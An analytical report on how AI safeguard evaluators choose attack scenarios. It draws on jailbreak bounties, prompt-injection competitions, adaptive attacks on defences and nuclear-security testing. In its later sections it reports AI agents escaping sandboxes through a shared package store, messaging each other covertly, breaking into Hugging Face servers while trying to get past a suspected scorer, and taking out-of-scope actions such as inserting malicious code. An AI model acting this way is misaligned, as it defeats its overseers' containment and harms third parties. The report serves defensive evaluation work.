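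Evidence that a company can stop a malicious administrator is poor evidence that it can stop an outside hacking team, and vice versa. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights might stop the administrator, but the hacking team might defeat the software that enforces it. The company might stop the team at the edge of its network, but the administrator already has access inside it.

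The evaluator could invent a third attacker with the administrator's access and the team's skill. A defence that holds against this attacker should hold against the other two. But the combined attacker may be impossible to imitate, since Gekker and colleagues found that no commercial red team can fully reproduce the skills of the strongest states. If the defence fails, the company may have to spend heavily to stop a kind of attacker that doesn't exist.

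Another approach is to test every attacker that no other plausible attacker matches or beats in all respects. Suppose the evaluator scores access and skill from 1 to 5 and judges that no plausible attacker has a total above 6. There are 15 possible attackers, and testing the five with a total of exactly 6 covers them all. If the evaluator adds a third quality on the same scale, such as knowledge of how models are trained, and raises the maximum total to 7, there are 35 possible attackers and covering them takes 15 tests. The share of tests saved falls from two-thirds to a little over half.

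Giving an attacker more resources doesn't always make the attack harder to stop. An accomplice, for example, can help an insider get around a two-person rule, but could also expose the insider if the company reads their messages.

A red team can also fail by chance. If it fails at the hardest case once, the sampling formula with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95% on its chance of success. Three independent failures lower the bound to 63%, and ten lower it to 26%. A single expensive exercise provides hardly any statistical evidence that the defence would hold again, so the evaluator needs to know why the attack failed. A finding that the team had no route to the weights because the machine has no network connection is much better evidence than a finding that the team ran out of time.

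The bound on the real attacker also depends on how well evaluators imitate that attacker. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that misuse evaluations work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of a model. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match states. Outsiders can't easily check whether evaluators match states, because the most capable states keep their abilities secret.

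Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much a tester's methods matter. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator who took the 5% result as the hardest case would have badly underestimated the model.

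Evaluators can compensate by using advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to retrain it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only while the weights stay secret, because anyone who steals them gets the same advantages. A developer's argument that its misuse safeguards are adequate may therefore depend on its argument that the weights are secure, even though the two are tested separately.

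### Extrapolating from near misses

Evaluators can send an AI model the same request thousands of times, which they can't do with a break-in. Because the model's answers vary at random, a request it nearly always refuses may occasionally work. How often that happens gives evaluators some information about requests that nobody has tried.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a model might do in a deployment much larger than the test. It uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to the query contains the unwanted behaviour. This measure distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in a hundred tries from one that does so once in a million, whereas a pass-or-fail test treats them the same. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

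Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that depend on the model, the queries and the behaviour. The evaluator measures elicitation probabilities for a small set, fits a curve to the ten highest, and extends it to larger values of n. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

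Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 works at least once in 10,000 tries, and one in 1,000 works at least once in 1,000 tries. These minimum success rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three-quarters. The next two rows assume that this pattern continues.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast chance that the worst query works on one try |
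|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

Sending each of 1,000 queries once would probably produce no successes. But a set of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that works about once in 49 tries, and an attacker who found it and sent it 150 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

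To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They then used small subsets to predict the results for larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries, not just the worst ones, did so 72% of the time.

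A forecast that is right to within a factor of ten isn't very precise, but it could still distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a thousand. Most of these results concern the chance that the model produces one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key word. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

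As in random sampling, the small set and the large one must come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while public models handle billions of queries a day. They expect the curve to extend that far, but checking this would be expensive. A curve fitted to clumsy jailbreaks also can't predict when somebody will invent a new kind.

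The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses new kinds more directly. If a red team makes n attempts and finds f₁ kinds of weakness exactly once each, the chance that the next attempt reveals a previously unseen kind is roughly

f₁ / n

Suppose 1,000 attempts reveal 20 kinds of weakness, ten of them only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is then 10/1,000, or 1%. The intuition is that a team that keeps finding the same few weaknesses has probably found most of them, while a team whose discoveries are nearly all new has many left to find. Ecologists use a related formula to estimate how many species remain unseen. If f₁ kinds have been seen exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, at least about f₁²/(2f₂) kinds are still missing. If five of the 20 kinds here were seen twice, at least about ten more remain to be found.

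The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied these ideas to software testing by treating a program's behaviours as species. This helps when a test finds no failures. Counting only failures would then give f₁ = 0 and an estimated risk of zero, which is far too reassuring. Harmless behaviours are much more common, so testers can use them to estimate the chance of seeing a new behaviour. If behaviours are defined finely enough that any new bug would also be a new behaviour, the chance of seeing a new bug can be no higher than the chance of seeing a new behaviour.

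AI red teams could count kinds of partial success, such as a login that worked but led nowhere, in the same way. The result would depend on how they defined a kind, since merging two similar jailbreaks into one can change f₁. Good red-teamers also learn from earlier attempts, so their attempts aren't independent draws. An attacker with a new idea is drawing from a different distribution than the red team did. A low estimate is probably most useful for deciding when a team has run out of discoveries with its current methods, and when to bring in a different team.

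### Attackers who respond to the results

Estimating the risk of an attack can change that risk, which isn't true of a flood or a software bug. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and picks the third. Any ranking the experts produce will therefore be wrong about which attack is most likely, however skilled they are.

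Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, which would cut the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut them to 200,000.

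B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis puts the whole budget into stopping B. But suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and find out whether it will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker then switches to A. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives:

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Splitting the defence saves 576,000:

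0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's original probabilities were correct. The mistake was to assume that the attacker would act on the same information. In a follow-up, Brown and Cox say that having analysts estimate attack probabilities may be "worse than useless" when attackers know things the analysts don't.

AI evaluators face this problem when they ask experts what attackers will probably do and use the answers to choose a representative set. An attacker can test a public model privately before acting, and may learn from a published report which attacks the developer tried. If the report describes thorough testing in English, for instance, attacking in another language becomes more attractive. Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of probabilities that attackers might act on and choosing the defence whose worst result across that range is least bad. For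 a red team, that would mean spending some of its effort on attacks that look unlikely and keeping the exact mix secret.

### Raising the price of an attack

A developer can accept all these objections and reply that no safeguard stops every attack. Testing can still make attacks harder to carry out, provided that the developer fixes the weaknesses it reveals. This is the best defence of an incomplete set of scenarios, because it doesn't require the set to contain every attack that works.

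In the example with 1,000 scenarios and five weaknesses, an attacker who tries scenarios at random needs 167 attempts on average to find one that works. If the evaluator finds three of the weaknesses and the developer fixes them, the average rises to 334. If each attempt costs $1,000, an amateur with $30,000 can make 30 attempts, and the fixes reduce the chance of success from 14% to 6%. Some amateurs would give up at those odds, or never start. Brown and Cox note that this kind of deterrence matters a great deal in security, though it has no place in the analysis of engineering failures. In their example, an attacker who could investigate both options would find 28% of the time that neither worked, and so wouldn't attack.

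The developer can also measure how much effort an attack takes more easily than it can prove that the attack is impossible. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues records how long red-teamers take to get past the safeguards. Testers can then try to refute a claim such as "an amateur would need three months".

Making weaknesses harder to find protects only against attackers who can't or won't keep searching. A state that can make all 1,000 attempts will find one of the two remaining weaknesses, so in this example the testing has only delayed it. If an attacker publishes a working method, everyone else can skip the search until the developer fixes the weakness.

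The price of an attempt can also fall. If AI agents cut it from $1,000 to $10, trying all 1,000 scenarios costs $10,000. The amateur with $30,000 can then find both remaining weaknesses and have $20,000 left.

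## What have chosen scenario sets missed in practice?

Sometimes two groups test the same kind of safeguard with different attacks and get opposite results, which shows what the first group's set left out. This has happened with jailbreaks and with prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads while working for someone else. For break-ins by AI agents, most of the evidence of what scenario sets missed comes from accidents.

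### Old attacks on new defences

People who invent a defence often test it on a published list of attacks that worked against earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve recent defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attackers that revised each attempt based on the system's response to the last. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

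| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
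| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every trial for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard fixed set, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. These results were accurate for that set, but none of its attacks were written with these defences in mind.

Secrecy didn't help much either. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how it works, yet the automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

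Replacing a fixed list of scenarios with an automated attacker would be an improvement, but a developer could still miss attacks that people would find. On a selected group of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try and one success was enough.

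These success rates don't measure what an amateur could do. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let them see some filters' confidence scores, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They still think filters are worth having against careless attackers.

Results also depend heavily on the scenarios, even when the attacker and the model stay the same. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes 1,050 trials on one small open-weight model, 50 in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never succeeded. An evaluator who picked five of the 21 at random would miss all seven scenarios with success rates above 70% about one time in ten, and an evaluator who wanted a good result could deliberately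 pick five where the attacker rarely succeeded.

Tests of monitoring have a similar problem. In a November 2026 case study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the choice of attacks could make a test of monitors misleading.

### Ten questions and thousands of hours

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's best-known bounty, in which the company invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, to attack a prototype of its classifiers. The bounty used only ten forbidden questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get them answered.

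The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the graders required roughly the full level of detail, nobody got more than six.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had installed the classifier. The mistake let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this. The red-teamers found it because they were attacking the whole system, although the bounty was meant to test the classifier.

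The bounty also tested a prototype that Anthropic couldn't have sold, because it refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained more practical classifiers, which raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests with jailbreaks held back from training, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. That is a good result, but people had spent the thousands of hours of the bounty attacking the earlier prototype.

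In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online and invited the public to get it to answer eight questions. The company reported that more than 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got the model to answer all eight, and one of these four found a universal jailbreak.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has survived 4,720 hours of attack has a 56% chance of surviving another 3,700:

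4,720 / (4,720 + 3,700) ≈ 0.56

Even if the system had not changed and the attackers were equally skilled, the chance of finding a universal jailbreak in the second test would have been only slightly below 50%. The bounty showed that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it was far too short to show that none existed.

Government testers found more. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Anthropic changed the system's architecture as a result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers, for which Anthropic drew on red-teamers from HackerOne, both government institutes and the research organisation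 FAR.AI. Using four sources of testers seems sensible after a bounty in which one group found nothing.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human effort are therefore becoming a poor measure of how thorough a search is, since a 5,000-hour bounty may be less thorough than a program running over a weekend.

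OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses a computer for its user, show how much testers' access matters. Before the product's release in July 2025, sixteen researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past its safeguards, sixteen of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. AISI, which could see the internal reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, found seven universal exploits. Ordinary attackers wouldn't have that access, so AISI's result doesn't measure what they would find. But OpenAI still needed to know about the exploits, and the 110 attempts were probably too few to reveal them all.

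### Forty-four scenarios and 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with a much broader set of scenarios than ten questions on one subject. AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. They added new ones every week.

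More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, which was only about one in 29, but every model failed repeatedly at every type of behaviour that the organisers targeted. If each model had faced only a few dozen attempts spread over the 44 scenarios, many of its weaknesses would have gone unnoticed.

The competition also shows that a scenario set can include every category of harm and still omit the most dangerous route of attack. Participants could attack an agent directly, by chatting with it, or indirectly, by planting instructions in material it would read. When they tried to make the agent take a forbidden action, 4.2% of sessions with direct attacks succeeded, compared with 36.8% of those with indirect attacks. An evaluator who tested forbidden actions only through chat could have counted the category as covered while underestimating the success rate of indirect attacks almost ninefold.

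Afterwards, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. After ten attempts, most models had broken their rules on nearly all of them.

Attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true, according to NIST's account of CAISI's work on a red-teaming competition. Evaluators choosing bounding scenarios can therefore rank attacks by results instead of expert opinion. A collection of attacks that worked on less robust models is also a poor test of a more robust one.

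Participants had little reason to look for harms outside the organisers' goals, because finding one would have won them nothing. Repeating the competition with new scenarios helps. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held its competition on indirect prompt injection once in late 2025 and five times between January and August 2026. Its scenarios are meant to match the difficulty of the work that leading models can now do, such as coding and using a computer, and a set written in early 2025 would be much too easy.

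### Two flaws that looked useless

A broad set of scenarios can still miss an attack that combines weaknesses from different categories. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such attack, also involving ChatGPT Agent, that was nearly missed.

CAISI's specialists found two previously unknown flaws in the product. Both were traditional software flaws, and the specialists first concluded that OpenAI's other security measures made them impossible to exploit. On further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent's behaviour. The combination succeeded about half the time. In certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computers an agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

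The first judgement seems to have been reasonable for the flaws on their own. If OpenAI had hired one team to test the software and another to test the model, the software team might have filed the flaws as harmless, and the model team might never have heard of them. CAISI avoided this by putting both kinds of specialist on the same team. (It also got some help from ChatGPT Agent itself in finding the flaws.)

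This attack needed two flaws and a hijacking at the same time, so a scenario set that covered every pair of weaknesses could still have missed it. An evaluator could test combinations of three, but would first have to include the two apparently useless flaws among the weaknesses to combine. That is a good reason for red teams to report weaknesses they couldn't exploit, as Gekker and colleagues recommend.

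AISI had a similar experience when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from start to finish, as a user would encounter them. Faults in the product's configuration let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. The individual parts could still have passed their own tests, because the faulty routes bypassed them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all the cases so far, the testers were trying to defeat the defence that failed. In July 2026, OpenAI was instead using ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an AI agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its released products. It relied on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments,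 to contain the agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

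Agents sometimes need to install software, and OpenAI didn't want them to fetch it from the public internet, so it gave them access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The sandboxes were secure only if the agents could use this store for nothing except installing packages, and that assumption failed. The agents shared the store, noticed each other's activity and began to leave messages there. They also reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the store that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's manufacturer knew about.

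A second assumption, that every task had a solution, was also wrong, because some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate any flag they needed. They then reasoned that the automated scorer might read the record of their actions and disqualify them for not using the intended weakness. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to find out how to get past a check that didn't exist.

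It is hard to imagine anyone listing this as a scenario beforehand. Even afterwards, the first explanation was incomplete. In July OpenAI said the models had been looking for secret information they could use to cheat. METR later found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers. A company that based its next scenario on the first account might secure the answers but leave its agents with the same reason to break out.

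OpenAI had plenty of warning that the package store was a weak point. Its technical report gives this sequence for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes in the store, and by 26 May some have used it to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the run needn't stop |
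| 4 July | The agents' activity makes the store crash |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the compromised store offline, blocks the known weaknesses and informs the manufacturer |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity inside its own systems |

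The repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed the routes OpenAI had found, but the agents found others in about a day. In effect, OpenAI had treated the earlier incidents as a fixed list of attacks. The twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested failed in much the same way, although in that case the adaptive attackers were part of the experiment.

In March, four months before the break-in, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their containers. But a test of the container alone wouldn't have examined the package store next to it, or what hundreds of agents might achieve by sharing discoveries. One agent gained control of the machine that hosted its sandbox, though OpenAI's network controls kept it off the internet until it found a way out through the package store.

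A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, AISI discovered that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real systems in a small number of runs (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI had deliberately given them this access because a real attacker would have it. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

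AISI had let the agents out of the test environment and assumed that they would stick to the task, whereas OpenAI had assumed that its agents couldn't get out. OpenAI, whose model was involved, says that AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. That is much better than OpenAI's own record earlier that month. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by the beginning of October.

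An evaluator using a small sample could easily have missed the problem. If every run had the same 10-in-122 chance of an out-of-scope action, a set of ten runs would have included none about 40% of the time.

AISI now tests for this kind of behaviour directly, though the need for such a scenario became clear only after a real incident. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

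### Safeguards that took longer to defeat

Some safeguards have become much harder to defeat, partly because of red-teaming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts tested each for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They found one for the first system in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

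That is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, live monitoring, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. For example, the joint testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Each time AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and AISI attacked it again. Near the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test. In ordinary use, it would probably have banned anyone who triggered so many warnings, so the hours AISI spent understate how hard the system would be to defeat.

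AISI's work made the safeguards better even though no one gave it a full list of attacks. This is strong evidence that incomplete sets can be useful.

The progress has been uneven, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher says it might take about 30 minutes to jailbreak one provider's latest model and five hours for another's. Models can be much easier to jailbreak outside the best-defended subjects, so a model may look robust in its developer's system card and then fail within hours of release on a kind of request the card didn't emphasise. AISI also found that protection can vary within a single category of misuse, with systems answering some harmful requests without any jailbreak. An evaluator could therefore make progress look rapid by testing the best provider's models on biology, or make it look stalled by choosing almost anything else.

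*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, May 2026) reports that AISI's red team got past the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours for biology in the earlier comparison, which may mean that strong protection is spreading to other subjects. However, this was only one attempt, and AISI's methods had improved since the biology test. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its trends report, so the relevant comparison has been how long each one takes to find.

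Hours from different tests can't be compared directly. The 4,720 hours of Anthropic's bounty are more than 600 times AISI's seven, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative strength of the systems, because the tests involved different systems and different people. The bounty total adds up the time of many participants, some of whom may have repeated each other's failures, while AISI counts the time its own specialists needed. Developers who report only the number of hours leave out the information needed to compare them.

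### Which failures become public

We can't tell from these cases how often a chosen set misses something important, because we know about them through people who found a failure and had a reason to publish it. A research team that breaks all twelve defences it attacks has much more to write about than one that spends six months attacking twelve and breaks none. Nasr and colleagues also picked their twelve to cover a range of techniques, so even a 100% failure rate wouldn't establish what share of all defences would fail.

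Selective publication can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. A developer has more reason to publicise a bounty that nobody won than one that was won within hours. Gray Swan's competitions pay for successful attacks and AISI is supposed to find weaknesses, while a company preparing a release would prefer that there were none. These incentives all affect which results become public, and their effects may not cancel out.

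Even the most thorough account of an incident may omit what an evaluator most needs. METR's investigators had unusually good access, spending six days at OpenAI and receiving about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The independent review therefore provides no evidence for OpenAI's statement that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident.

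To its credit, METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This suggests that voluntary investigations will tend to be a little gentler than compulsory ones.

Scenario sets miss failures that nobody notices. OpenAI did not connect the suspicious activity on its own systems with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity itself. If the intruder had been quieter or Hugging Face less attentive, there might have been no case to report.

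According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious incidents in depth, preferably with independent researchers. It had already documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. Such logs would give a better count of failures, but a failure rate also requires a count of the tests that the same systems passed. Twenty serious failures would be alarming if developers had relied on 50 sets of scenarios, but much less so if they had relied on 5,000. To calculate that rate, companies would have to register each set before running it and report every result.

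## How have nuclear regulators justified testing only some attacks?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has staged mock attacks on power plants since 1991. It publishes how many of these attacks the plants stopped and how many they didn't, a record that AI developers don't yet keep. It has also had to explain to Congress, the public and the courts why its tests leave out some attacks.

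### From a threat to a mock attack

The NRC first specifies a design basis threat, which is the attacker that a licensed plant must be able to defeat. Power plants must stop attackers who want to release radiation. Two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also stop anyone trying to steal it.

The outline of the threat is public. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule that updated the outline after the attacks of 11 September 2001, describes attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They may come in one group or several, use vehicle bombs on land or water, and attack computers. The number of attackers, their weapons and the size of their bombs are secret, and the NRC can change these details without rewriting the rule.

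To decide on the number of attackers, NRC staff looked at the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They also studied the few known assaults on guarded facilities and terrorists' training manuals. Some members of the public wanted the threat to include at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC pointed out that one official report treated that day as four hijackings, while the FBI treated it as a single act by four teams. The same event can therefore be counted as one group of 19 or as four groups of about five.

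The attackers may also have help from a passive insider, who supplies information, or an active one, who might open a door or join the assault. The 2007 rule removed the word "individual" from the description of the insider threat, so more than one employee may be involved. The NRC declined to count police officers and National Guard soldiers posted outside a plant as insiders, because they don't work for the plant and can't walk around its protected area unescorted. It would treat any of them found to be working with terrorists as outside attackers.

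The plant then identifies its target sets, and the NRC reviews them. A target set is a minimum combination of equipment and operator actions whose joint loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. Reactors have backup systems, so destroying a single pump shouldn't be enough. *Safeguards Performance Assessment Program* (2000), a draft guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, gives the example of a target set with six components. If the attackers destroy five and the guards save the sixth, the defence has succeeded. By 2025, however, the NRC called an exercise "marginal" if the attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them.

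Until 2026 the NRC's inspectors wrote the scenarios themselves. According to an NRC background paper, they spent a week at the plant touring the site, studying its defence plan and playing out attacks on a tabletop, then wrote scenarios with advice from US special forces. The mock attackers planned their mission in detail, and the plant had two weeks to object to anything it considered unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. In a second week on site, the attackers fought an extra shift of guards, using laser equipment and blanks, while the regular shift kept protecting the plant.

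The design basis threat is a bounding scenario, since a plant that can defeat the strongest specified attacker should also defeat weaker ones of the same kind. The way inspectors chose the routes of attack resembled Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, they picked the scenarios most likely to reveal weaknesses. They did not try to match the mix of attacks that terrorists would probably attempt.

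### What a private guard force can defeat

In the 2007 rule, the NRC wrote that "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". It considers tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and doesn't claim to cover the worst case. It sets the threat at the largest adversary that it believes a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against.

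The law leaves room for a limit of this kind. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define the term. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may accept some risk under this standard but can't consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. The NRC's regulations require plants to provide "high assurance" that they don't pose an unreasonable risk. Neither standard is numerical, unlike the requirement for civil aircraft that Littlewood and Strigini discussed.

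The government is supposed to deal with larger threats. This division goes back to 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The NRC's predecessor decided that plants didn't have to defend themselves against enemies of the United States, and a court upheld the decision the following year. The first design basis threat, in 1977, covered only people with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside information. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs, partly because of the World Trade Center bombing the year before. When the industry objected that the 1967 rule exempted it, the NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was much more practical than defending against missiles.

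This standard's weakness is that it combines how strong attackers are with how much private guards can be expected to stop. If terrorists became twice as strong and private guards could do nothing more to stop them, the NRC could keep the same threat and plants could go on passing the same test. A pass would still show that the plant was doing its share, but the public's safety would also depend on how well others dealt with attacks beyond that threat.

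The NRC can't order the military to protect a plant. It also declined to set a fixed division between the plants' responsibilities and the government's, arguing that they should plan together for as many kinds of attack as possible. Joint planning is sensible, but without a fixed division it is hard to hold anyone responsible for stopping an attack slightly larger than the design basis threat. The NRC expects guards who meet such an attack to keep fighting with a "graded reduction in effectiveness". That may be right, but exercises that stop at the design basis threat can't show how quickly a defence would weaken against a larger attack.

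The standard also assumes that the plant should operate. If a private security force can't defeat a plausible attacker, a regulator could conclude that the government is responsible for defending against that attacker, or that a private company shouldn't run the facility until someone can protect it.

### The airliner problem

After 11 September, a crashed airliner was the most obvious attack to include. Of the 919 comments the NRC received on its proposed rule, about 820 called for barriers against aircraft, such as a ring of steel beams and cables around the plant. The NRC rejected the barriers and left aircraft out of the design basis threat.

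The NRC reasoned that shooting down an airliner takes weapons that only the military should have. Other agencies would try to prevent hijackings through measures such as stronger cockpit doors and air marshals, and plants would prepare to limit the damage if a plane hit. The NRC said that engineering studies of a few plants had found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release dangerous radioactivity. In March 2006 it also held a tabletop exercise with the FBI, the military and the Department of Homeland Security to check who would do what.

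The advocacy group Public Citizen, a local campaign group and the state of New York challenged the rule in court. In their brief, Public Citizen and its co-petitioner argued that the NRC had never adequately explained how it decides what a private force can be expected to defeat. They also argued that the limit was really based on cost, which the law doesn't allow.

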